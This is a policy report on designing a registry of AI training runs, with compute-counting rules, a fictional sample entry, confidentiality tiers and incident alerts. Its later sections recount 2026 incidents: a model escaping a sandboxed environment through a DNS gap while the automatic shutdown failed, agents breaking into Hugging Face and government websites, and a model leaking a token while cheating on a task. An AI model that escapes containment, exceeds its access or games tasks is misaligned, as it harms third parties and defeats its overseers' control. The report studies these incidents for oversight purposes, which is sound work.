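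The hardest cases involve models made from other models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations. A regulator would count 10^26 operations if it added up the compute, but only 10^25 if it counted just the largest component. Erben and colleagues lean towards counting the largest, since combining models doesn't improve them in proportion to the compute used to train them. They admit that developers could exploit this rule to hide compute, although they had seen no sign of it.

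Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, which raises a similar question about which compute to count. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to write the examples if they could be reused to train other models, just as nobody counts the effort people put into writing books. They would include it if the examples depended on the current state of the model in training, as AlphaGo Zero's games did. This distinction is sensible but may not match the law, because a recital in the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

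Developers have their own guidance on such questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* gives the advice of an industry association whose members include leading AI developers:

- Count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers.
- Leave out calculations that the computers repeat only to save memory.
- Leave out experimental versions that the developer abandoned.
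- Treat components as one model if the developer trained them together, and as separate models if it didn't.
- Ignore small items that change the total by less than 5%.

It also suggests that when several versions of the same underlying model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one every six months.

Several of these rules lower the count, which would benefit the companies that wrote the advice. Still, most of the rules make sense for estimating what a model can do, since an abandoned experiment adds nothing directly to the finished model. Erben and colleagues, writing for a regulator, also leave out abandoned versions. They are more lenient about small items and would let developers skip detailed records for techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute.

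These rules make outside checks harder. Chips also use electricity during abandoned experiments and repeated calculations, so an estimate based on a site's power would normally exceed an honest developer's declaration. A regulator who found such a gap couldn't treat it as evidence of cheating without knowing what else the chips had been doing. To show that, the developer would have to account for all the compute at the site, including compute that doesn't count towards any threshold.

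Even the approved methods can give different results. For 23 models with enough published information, estimates from hardware and from model size differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and take the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. A developer with estimates of 0.9 × 10^26 and 1.26 × 10^26 would then have a total of about 1.06 × 10^26, just over the American threshold. In the study's annex, they recommend the harmonic mean instead, which gives 1.05 × 10^26. The difference is tiny, but a law would have to specify which to use. Most models are so far from the threshold that these differences don't matter.

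### How small a run could outsiders find?

When legislators lower a compute threshold, they don't make the additional runs any easier to detect. Just as the satellite catalog has a 10 cm limit, outside observation of AI has a physical limit, which depends on how large a data center must be before people notice and identify it.

The earlier figures give a rough idea of that floor. This estimate uses the same chips, at 10^15 operations per second and 40% use, and assumes that each needs 1.74 kW, including its share of other equipment.

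| Size of a 90-day run | Chips needed | IT power needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10^25 operations | About 3,200 | About 6 MW |
| 10^26 operations | About 32,000 | About 56 MW |
| 10^27 operations | About 320,000 | About 560 MW |

The Federation of American Scientists concentrated on data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings with no distinctive equipment outside. Epoch AI says that its database may miss many sites below 100 MW. A run of 10^27 operations would need one of the largest sites in the world, or several big ones. A run of 10^26 could fit in a data center near the limit of what outsiders can recognize, and a run of 10^25 could fit in one far below that limit. More efficient chips would reduce the power that each of these runs needs.

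The EU's threshold is therefore well below the level at which anyone could notice the necessary computers from above. That doesn't make it a bad threshold, since most developers will probably obey the law and the Commission can fine those that don't. But for runs between 10^25 and 10^26, it will depend almost entirely on developers' honesty, cloud companies' records and employees who are willing to talk. Legislators who lower a threshold because smaller runs now produce more capable models should expect to rely on all three even more.

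The declared and observed lists of objects in orbit have different gaps. A state may neglect to register a large satellite that radar can see, and a fragment too small for radar has no owner who would declare it. For AI, the gaps overlap, because the smaller training runs that outsiders can't detect are also the ones a developer could most easily leave out of its reports.

### Data centers in orbit

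Several companies want to put AI chips on satellites, where satellite tracking and the tracking of training runs would apply to the same objects. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reviews their plans. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, which would place its own AI chips in an orbit with almost constant sunlight. In early 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. Twelve satellites in a Chinese constellation were already working and had run Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

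The main attraction of orbital data centers is electricity, since a solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Launch costs are the main obstacle. Forethought estimates that orbital data centers would compete with those on Earth at a launch price of around $100 per kilogram. The price was about $1,500 when it published its analysis in May 2026. It doubts that they will provide a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, unless AI transforms the economy sooner. They would probably run finished models at first, because training requires faster connections between chips than satellites can easily provide.

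If someone trained a large model in orbit, the tracking network would easily find the hardware. Observers could estimate its power from its solar panels, much as analysts estimate a data centre's power from its cooling fans. Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre. If the panels turn a quarter of that into electricity, a 56 MW run would need about 165,000 square metres of them, or roughly 23 football pitches, spread across the satellites involved. A telescope or an imaging radar could measure panels of that size, which would give an upper limit on the compute.

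Further evidence of a training run would be harder to get from a satellite than from a data center on Earth. Nobody can fit a power meter to a satellite once it is in orbit or send an inspector to look at its chips, so a government that wanted such evidence would have to require the instruments before launch. The operator would still have records, but might keep them in a different country from the one that registered the satellite. Neither the UN register nor the US catalog would help, because a data center satellite's entries would be the same whether its chips were running a model for customers or training a new one.

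## What should an entry contain, and who should see it?

Outsiders can often find the site of a training run and estimate the most compute it could have used. A registry would have to get nearly everything else from the developer or its suppliers, so each entry should show who supplied each fact and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

The entry below was designed for this report and borrows from satellite catalogs and published proposals for AI registries. No government or researcher is known to have proposed this exact form, and the companies in it are fictional.

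### One run, from notice to retirement

On 1 March 2027 a developer called Larkmoor tells the registry that it will start a large training run in two weeks. It plans to rent 60,000 chips for 90 days from a provider called Ostrey Cloud. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and Larkmoor expects to achieve 40% of that, which would give about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in total. The registry gives the run a permanent 16-digit number and marks every fact as "declared". It then asks Ostrey Cloud whether Larkmoor has reserved the chips. Ostrey Cloud says yes, so the registry marks the provider and the site as "confirmed".

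Training starts on 15 March. After 40 days a network fault stops it for ten days, and Larkmoor resumes from a saved copy. The run keeps its number because it is still the same computation. If Larkmoor had used the saved copy to start two different runs, each would have received a new number and a link to the original.

The run ends on 13 June. Larkmoor declares 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The total is a fifth less than planned because the run was paused and the chips achieved only 36% of their theoretical speed. The entry keeps both the planned and declared totals, since a large unexplained gap between them would give officials a reason to call the developer.

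Ostrey Cloud's billing records confirm that the chips ran for 115.2 million chip-hours, but not what they did. At typical utilization rates of 20% to 60%, they would have performed between 0.8 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26 operations, so Larkmoor's figure is plausible. But if the chips achieved 50%, Larkmoor could have used more than a quarter of the chip-hours for an undeclared second run of nearly 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold. The registry should therefore mark the chip-hours as confirmed and the compute as declared, because a single "verified" stamp on the whole entry would hide this difference.

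In July Larkmoor uses another 0.3 × 10^26 operations to improve the model, this time on its own computers, where no outside company keeps the records. Its staff start using the model on 1 August, and it goes on sale as Heron 3 on 20 September. A version specialized for programming gets its own entry, which gives only the additional compute and links to Heron 3. Readers can add the two figures to get that version's total under California's rule, and can add up the industry's compute without counting the original run twice.

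Larkmoor withdraws Heron 3 on 30 June 2029. By then the entry looks like this:

| Field | Content | Declared or confirmed | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 7305 1184 2969 0412 | The registry issued it | Everyone, after release |
| Developer and model | Larkmoor, Heron 3 | Confirmed at release | Everyone, after release |
| Provider and site | Ostrey Cloud, one named data center | Confirmed by the provider | Registry staff |
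| Planned compute | 1.9 × 10^26 | Declared | Registry staff |
| Actual compute | 1.8 × 10^26, including later training | Declared; the provider confirmed 115.2 million chip-hours | Registry staff; the public sees "above 10^26" |
| Source models | Heron 2, which wrote some of the training data | Declared | Registry staff |
| Main training | 15 March to 13 June 2027 | Confirmed by the provider | Registry staff |
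| First internal use | 1 August 2027 | Declared | Registry staff |
| Release and withdrawal | 20 September 2027 and 30 June 2029 | Confirmed | Everyone |
| Status | Withdrawn, parameters kept | Withdrawal confirmed, storage declared | Everyone |
| Emergency contact | Larkmoor's duty desk | Answered a test call on 4 June 2029 | Registry staff, who pass on messages |

A model's status field has to work differently from a satellite's. A satellite that burns up in the atmosphere is gone, but a company that has kept a withdrawn model's parameters can put the model back into service. Larkmoor could say that it had deleted them, but nobody could confirm that every copy was gone. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't retire the model at all. McKernon and colleagues point out that nobody can then cut off access after finding a dangerous flaw, and they would require every entry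 to state which parts of a model are public.

### What the 2024 proposal would collect

*AI Model Registries*, the 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues, includes many of the fields in the Larkmoor entry, such as a unique name, a status, the compute used, the cloud provider and an emergency contact. It leaves out planned compute and the exact site, and it doesn't mark individual facts as declared or confirmed. It also includes many fields that the Larkmoor entry lacks, including the number of parameters, training data, architecture, security measures and test results.

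McKernon and colleagues give two reasons for not requiring registration before training. Early information is unreliable because a developer can't yet report test results or the compute used in later training. Many models also never reach the public, so registering them all would create a lot of paperwork. They acknowledge that a model can do harm before release and that regulators in other fields require earlier registration, for example for new drugs before clinical trials.

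The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has since strengthened the case for an earlier notice. Narayan notes that most of the AI agents responsible were copies of an internal OpenAI research model that the public had never used. A registry that listed models only at release would have had no entry for it. The objection about unreliable information is easy to answer, because the first notice can be short and the developer can add the rest later.

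Compute is the easiest of the disputed fields to justify, for the same reasons that lawmakers use it in their thresholds. However, as McKernon and colleagues acknowledge, the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.4 × 10^25 two years later. McKernon and colleagues would still collect the figure, including compute used in any later training, and require it to be within 10% of an independent assessment. That tolerance is too strict, since the two usual methods of estimating compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. An honest developer could fail just by using a different method from the assessor, so the registry should specify one.

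The amount of training data is another indicator of capability, and the type of data can reveal a specialized danger. For example, a model trained on genetic sequences may deserve attention even if it is much smaller than other models. But developers regard their data as a competitive advantage, and listing sources could expose them to copyright lawsuits. McKernon and colleagues would therefore have developers report the number of tokens and choose the types of data from a menu, without naming the sources. This is a sensible compromise, and the menu would be easy to add to the Larkmoor entry.

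A model's architecture is the design of its components and how they fit together. Officials need to know something about it to interpret the numbers in an entry, because a model with an efficient design can outperform a larger one. But architecture is among developers' most closely guarded secrets, and a detailed description could help a competitor or a foreign state build a better model. Officials would also struggle to check the description, which gives developers an incentive to keep it vague. McKernon and colleagues would accept enough detail for an expert to distinguish the model from similar ones but not to copy it. The Larkmoor entry leaves architecture out, because the registry can identify a run without it and an inspector could examine it at the company's offices.

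They would also leave out the locations of data centers, because these could help saboteurs and spies and they saw no clear, immediate benefit for policymakers. This was probably a mistake, because nobody can check a cloud company's records or install a power meter without knowing where the chips are. The locations of many large sites are already public. Which run is happening at which site is more sensitive, and only the registry's staff need to know that.

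### Limiting who sees what

Space-Track shares more information with satellite operators than with the public, and more still with governments that have signed agreements. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests something similar for AI. Developers would describe their current and upcoming training runs only to the government. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed their own. SpaceX sets a similar condition, sending free warnings only to operators that share their satellites' predicted paths.

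These levels would keep Larkmoor's plans from its competitors, though not perfectly. If Larkmoor warned other developers that a model in training had become very good at breaking into computers, they would learn that it had such a model, even if the warning left out the compute and training method. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. A technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard, which other developers would receive, and a capability, which they wouldn't.

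McKernon and colleagues would let anyone look up whether a model is registered, so that customers could avoid illegal ones. But even with such a limited search, a competitor could look up "Heron 3" every morning and, when the result changed, learn that its release was close. The registry could prevent this by showing results only for models already on sale, or by requiring users to enter the identifier that the developer gives its customers.

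The second idea to borrow is a public entry with some details withheld, as when the satellite catalog lists a restricted satellite without its orbit. New York's AI law already applies a version of this to documents. Under the text reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, developers may redact the documents they must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The satellite catalog gives no such explanation when it omits an orbit.

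In the Larkmoor entry, the withheld fields protect the site, the exact compute and the sources of the training data. But if the public could see in March that Larkmoor had started a run, competitors would know to expect a new model later that year. Removing the company's name wouldn't help much, because there may be only a dozen or so candidates, and analysts know which of them has just opened a large data center. The registry could instead publish only the number of unreleased runs, updated every three months so that nobody could match a change to a particular week.

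The registry should also withhold the same fields for every developer. If it hid the compute only for models that worried officials, readers could identify those models by the blanks. The satellite catalog has this weakness, since a missing orbit usually means the object belongs to the military or came from a military launch.

New York may have trouble with anonymity for the same reason. From 2028 the state will publish yearly summaries of safety incidents without naming the developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). With so few developers, a reader could probably use news reports to match many of the incidents to companies.

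The third thing to borrow from satellite tracking is an emergency contact who can be reached at any hour. But a public list of the people who can stop a training run would be useful to anyone who wanted to bribe, threaten or deceive them. New York avoids this by leaving each developer's three contacts off its public list. Under the law, however, their job is to receive inquiries from the state's AI office and other government bodies, so a company could name three lawyers who don't know how to stop a run.

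The Larkmoor entry lists a staffed desk instead of a person, and the registry passes on messages without revealing the address. This arrangement also avoids the delay that Space-Track's private setting can cause in an emergency. If the registry accepted messages only about active runs, an accepted message would still reveal that Larkmoor had a run in progress, so the registry should accept messages for any registered developer and give the same acknowledgement every time. The test call is there because satellite operators have found that many of the contacts they write to never reply.

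### Secrets that no telescope can find

Amateurs with telescopes can often find an orbit that the United States withholds, which limits how much the government can hide or get wrong in its official catalog. Outsiders can rarely uncover a withheld training detail. Employees may leak it, but outside estimates of training compute are unreliable. If Larkmoor's declared compute were false and the registry's staff failed to notice, the public would probably never find out.

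A registry that keeps details secret therefore needs someone outside the developer who can see them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that California's law is meant to combine trust in companies with checks by government bodies, but that the state still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems. The state-licensed examiners in New York's proposed second RAISE Act could do some of this work if they get enough time and access. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited access to company information.

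Examiners also need records to still exist when they arrive. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *The RAISE Act*, the version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 would have made developers keep their full safety plans and all supporting test data for five years. The final law's five-year rule covers only text that developers remove from published documents.

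A registry could require developers to keep their training logs without collecting the logs itself. When Larkmoor finished its run, it would calculate a cryptographic hash of the logs, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one digit. The registry would store the string, and an examiner who visited two years later could recalculate it to check that the logs hadn't changed. A thief who stole the string would learn nothing useful. This wouldn't catch a developer that falsified its logs before filing, but it would expose one that rewrote them after an accident.

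### Protecting the file

A spy who obtained a complete registry would learn which companies were training the most powerful models, where the chips were, and when each model would be finished and worth stealing. Suppliers, landlords or staff separately know many of these facts, but the registry would save the spy the work of gathering them.

Governments don't always protect such files. In 2015 a group based in China stole 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, and a nun and two pacifists once broke into a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium and stayed for several hours. McKernon and colleagues cite both cases as reasons to collect little information about hardware. Yet their proposal would have developers describe how they protect their models' parameters and report test results that could reveal dangerous abilities. A thief with both could choose the most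 dangerous model and read about its defences before attacking. Developers should keep those documents at their own offices, where inspectors can read them, and the registry should record only the date of the last inspection.

A registry with only a few hundred entries could keep its confidential fields on computers with no internet connection and let only a few people use them. The satellite catalog has to be online because its users need tens of thousands of new orbits every day. The registry could also store the sites separately from the developers' names, so that someone who stole one file would still need the other, and delete a site once the developer no longer kept the model there. These measures wouldn't stop a corrupt employee with access to everything, so the registry should also record who opens each entry.

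### Who should keep it?

Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government body needs to receive this kind of information. The body must keep the information secret, understand it, have the legal power and resources to act on it, and be independent enough to act impartially. No existing candidate clearly has all four.

New York chose a civil regulator, its Department of Financial Services. The department's AI office, DIGIT, must let only authorized staff see developers' reports on the internal use of their models. These reports and reports of serious safety incidents are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office's registration portal requires a login, and the state's announcement of it didn't name any company that had registered, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

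However, the exemption may not cover a registry of training runs, because it lists the two kinds of report but not the disclosure statements that developers file when they register. If DIGIT used its power over those statements to ask about training runs, developers would probably have to rely on the public-records law's general exception for trade secrets. They would have good reason to ask for firmer protection before disclosing a site or a training date.

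A security agency would probably be better at protecting the file. The 2025 version of New York's law would have sent safety plans to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Under a law posted on the New York State Senate's website, the division already handles cyberattack reports that are exempt from the public-records law, and may share them with federal law enforcement. But a security agency might also withhold too much. The US military, which decides what to publish in the satellite catalog, withheld the orbits of weather satellites and spent rocket stages for years with little apparent benefit. Security agencies also want to use powerful AI models, which could make them reluctant to restrict a developer they depend on.

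A federal registry could cover developers in every state, and McKernon and colleagues prefer a national registry because it would have stronger enforcement powers. But the current administration's approach would be a poor model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a federal framework for AI models that amounted to a licensing system. The government still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

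Developers might prefer an industry body, since satellite operators have successfully pooled their plans through one. Such a body could pass warnings between developers quickly, but it could not make anyone join or tell the truth. McKernon and colleagues also warn against handing regulatory work to private companies. They point to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and to Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft, which investigators later criticized.

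A civil regulator therefore looks best suited to keep the full file. It would have fewer reasons than a security agency to keep everything secret, and more power than an industry body to demand corrections. The security agency would test the regulator's defences, and the industry body would handle only warnings between developers.

In the United States, several states may end up sharing the job. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes New York's and California's laws as harmonized, which should make the two states' reports easier to compare. Narayan argues that New York could share its confidential reports through the financial regulators' platform without new legislation. New York's law does let DIGIT send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to other government bodies, after considering factors such as how serious an incident is and whether agencies need to coordinate. DIGIT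 may also consider the danger to trade secrets and cybersecurity.

Under the law, these reports remain exempt from disclosure after DIGIT shares them, but the exemption covers only New York's public-records law. Protection for a copy held in another state would depend on that state's law or on the platform's own agreements. The states should settle how copies will be protected before they send any reports, because a journalist or a competitor could request them from the state with the weakest rules.

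A federal system might not reduce the number of copies either. California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). But under New York's version, a developer that reports incidents to the federal government must send DIGIT a copy at the same time.

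Each additional copy of an entry gives thieves another chance to steal it. If one copy had a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of five equally secure and independent copies would be almost 10%. States could avoid most of this risk by answering each other's questions instead of sharing files. California could ask New York whether Larkmoor had declared a run above 10^26 operations, and New York could reply without sending the site or the training dates. If California had a good reason to see more, its officials could read the entry in New York.

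## What could a registry warn about, and who would report to it?

Officials would learn from Larkmoor's entry who is training a large model, where, and with how much compute. A collision warning is more useful because it gives a satellite operator the time and probability of a possible collision. Afterwards, trackers can measure how far apart the two objects actually were and check whether their error estimates were accurate.

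Nobody can turn the size of a training run into a forecast like that. Compute gives some indication of what the finished model will be able to do, but not of who will use it, for what purpose, or how well their targets can defend themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly says that training compute has limited power to predict risk because it doesn't reflect how models spread through the economy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risk from past accidents and known ways of failing. It still recommends compute thresholds, mainly because governments can count compute.

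### How well does compute predict dangerous abilities?

The best-measured link is between compute and a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Lower loss usually goes with greater ability, but that link is looser, and the link between greater ability and greater danger is looser still. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defended compute as a first filter while calling it "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks".

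More recent work mostly explains why training compute is becoming a worse proxy. No published study seems to have tested directly how well it predicts, for example, a model's ability to break into computers or help design a pathogen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the compute used in the first stage of training as its example of how a regulatory measure can go wrong. The strongest piece of evidence is still McCandlish's disclosure that some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations.

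Part of the problem is that developers can improve a model after its main training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements, such as fine-tuning, can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the upper end is twice the American threshold. Many of these improvements need little compute, so they would barely change the total in a registry.

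A developer or user can also let a finished model work on each problem for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a compute threshold as capable as models above it. Many of the techniques stop helping after a while, which limits the danger, but the paper reproduces one result in which performance kept improving as compute per task rose 10,000-fold. The paper suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold law imposes duties based on compute used this way. Such a duty would be awkward to write because the amount of compute depends on each user's request and nobody knows it when training ends.

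Testing a model reveals dangerous abilities more directly than knowing how much compute was used to train it. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be dangerously good at hacking. By 1 September it had confirmed this with more tests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Even with access to the model, OpenAI needed more than three weeks to be sure. A registry official who knew only Astra's compute could not have reached that conclusion.

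Tests are also limited, because they cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. They also need a model to test, so a government can't use them to decide beforehand which runs to watch. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a reasonable compromise in which compute sets a minimum level of scrutiny and dangerous-capability tests can raise it.

OpenAI has suggested another measure, perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that the company wants developers to agree on limits and show that their safeguards work before they pass each one, with progress tracked partly by perplexity. A registry could record perplexity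 because it would reflect better algorithms as well as more compute. But developers would have to measure it on the same secret text, since a model that had seen the text in training would get a misleadingly low score. A model that predicts text well also isn't necessarily good at hacking.

### Five kinds of warning

A registry therefore can't forecast harm, but its staff could pass on news that somebody can act on. The table lists five kinds of warning that seem worthwhile. The scheme is inferred from the incidents of 2026 and how satellite warnings work.

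| Warning | Trigger | Who should receive it | What they could do | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run is nearing a threshold | The declared plan or running total | The developer and its regulator | File notices, book testers | Some paperwork |
| Computing capacity has no matching declaration | Chips or power that declared work doesn't explain | Registry staff only | Question the owner, check cloud records, inspect | Staff time, or a diplomatic row if the site is abroad |
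| Someone has breached security or stolen a model | Copied parameters or leaked credentials | Security agencies, cloud companies, exposed developers | Block accounts, change passwords, look for the stolen copy | Hours of interrupted work |
| Tests have found a dangerous capability | A result above an agreed level | Specialist agencies, then other developers | Restrict the model, strengthen defences | A delayed product and paused research |
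| Others may repeat an incident | An escape, a break-in or a near miss | Every registered developer | Check for the same flaw | A few hours of checking |

Only the first warning resembles an orbital prediction. A developer can calculate how long a run will take to reach a threshold by dividing the remaining operations by the rate at which its chips perform them. The 100,000-chip site described earlier would take almost six days to get from 80% of the American threshold to 100%, and Colossus 2 would take about six hours. For the largest sites, a warning at 80% would come too late to arrange anything, so the warning should be based on the plan that the developer files before training.

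The second warning will often be wrong. Suppose there are 200 large sites, two of which are hiding a run, and a method catches 90% of hidden runs but wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. On average, it will raise about 12 alarms, of which only about two are right. Officials should respond to such an alarm by calling the owner to ask about it, and should not share it with the press. *The Closing Window* (2026) also considers developers who spread a run over many clusters that are each too small to monitor. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or have internet providers look for suspicious transfers between them. Limiting memory would restrict a lot of innocent computing, and a competent adversary might get around the checks on transfers, according to the paper.

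Model theft needs the fastest warning, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours. A warning sent the next day would be too late to stop the copying, but cloud companies could still watch for customers running the model. Smaller leaks also matter, such as when one of OpenAI's internal models, while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, published a researcher's GitHub token (a password for an online code store) in a public repository.

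News of a dangerous capability should go first to people who can reduce the danger. Kolt and colleagues suggest that reports about hacking might go to cybersecurity agencies and reports about biology to biosecurity agencies, instead of all going to one office. A mistaken warning could waste a lot of time and computing. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused a significant number of Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. It put the computing needed to monitor its models at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Thieves can also learn from a warning which model is worth stealing, so the warning shouldn't say where the model is.

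The incidents of 2026 make the best case for the last kind of warning. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says these models hadn't technically escaped, because somebody had accidentally given them internet access. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test.

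All three companies had tested models that could hack, and the tests turned out to be connected to the internet. After the first case, a short message could have told every developer to check the network settings of its tests and its contractors' tests. The check would have taken each developer perhaps an afternoon, and it might have prevented one of the other cases, depending on the order in which they happened.

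Such messages should include near misses. Satellite operators would have very little to learn from if they recorded only collisions. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harm from AI systems already in use.

### Reporting deadlines

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours when its law takes effect in 2027. In low orbit, operators can get warnings five to seven days before a close approach, and an approach less than three days away counts as an emergency. In the case SpaceX described, the Starlink satellite had five hours before the encounter and reacted within an hour of detection of the new danger. If the tracking service had taken 72 hours to report the other satellite's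 manoeuvre, the warning would have arrived almost three days after the encounter.

The comparison is a little unfair, since the AI deadlines apply after something has gone wrong, while an orbital warning comes before. Fifteen days is a sensible time in which to investigate an accident and write it up, but it is too long for an alert that others need in order to protect themselves. The state laws use the same report for both purposes.

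A registry could let a developer send a few sentences through the emergency desk as soon as it knew that others might be exposed, and send the full report later. Developers should be able to send that first warning within hours, since at least one already aims to decide within an hour whether to pause its own work. OpenAI said in August that it aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

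At present the delay can be much longer than any of these deadlines. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. Australian authorities heard about it in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records, but the delay kept the authorities from checking for themselves for three months.

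How a law defines an incident can matter more than how quickly it must be reported. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the year's incidents might not have met either test, so the law may not have required developers to report them.

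### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model was working on a research question in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up website addresses, and used that gap to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

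OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed other incidents involving federal websites. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. A registry that recorded when runs stopped and resumed would have settled when the pause began.

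The table compares these events with the state deadlines, assuming that both laws had applied and that the escape counted as a reportable incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 September | The model reaches the chatbot, staff stop the run, and the pause begins |
| 23 September | A report would be due under New York's 72-hour rule |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces the pause |
| 1 October | The pause ends |
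| 5 October | A report would be due under California's 15-day rule |

Under New York's rule, officials would have known two days before the public. California's rule would have allowed the report to arrive four days after the pause ended. Either way, only the government would have received the report, although other developers had more use for it.

With an alert system, OpenAI could have told other developers on the evening of 20 September to check the DNS filtering in their training environments and test their automatic shutdowns. Engineers could have started both jobs that night, and OpenAI would not have had to reveal the model's size or purpose. The alert should go to registered developers before anyone publishes it, because an attacker could use the same gap.

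The run's entry would have been less help beforehand, because nothing in it (compute, site or starting date) would have suggested that this model was about to get out. Afterwards, the registry would have shown that the run was abandoned. OpenAI said it would train a replacement from scratch with further alignment improvements, and that run would have appeared as a new entry once it started.

The registry could also have helped anyone who wanted to respond to the pause, such as a competitor deciding whether to slow down too. The competitor would want to know whether OpenAI had stopped, and for how long, but in September it had only a press statement. Records from OpenAI's cloud providers, or a power meter at its data centers, could have shown whether large-scale training had stopped. If it had, the registry could have marked the pause as confirmed.

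Earlier that summer, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. On 18 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A registry that listed planned runs would have shown officials the postponement.

The company has since changed its safeguards. It says a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and that frontier training runs have no live internet access. Other developers could copy both measures, but they could not read about them until November.

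### What would developers get out of it?

A satellite operator that reports its plans gets warnings that protect its own property, but an AI developer that reports an incident mostly protects other people and may get into trouble for it. The break-in at Hugging Face led to a Senate investigation. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing unintended behavior by its models, and the company published six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) covered the reports the same day in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, while a more secretive competitor got no such coverage.

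Shared alerts are the most obvious thing to offer developers in return for reporting. If 15 developers each had one incident a year that others might repeat, each would send one alert and receive 14. Kolt and colleagues propose that only contributors receive alerts, which is fair and gives developers a reason to join. But a developer left out could repeat an incident that harms people outside the industry, so urgent alerts should go to everyone. The registry could reserve fuller reports and technical advice for contributors.

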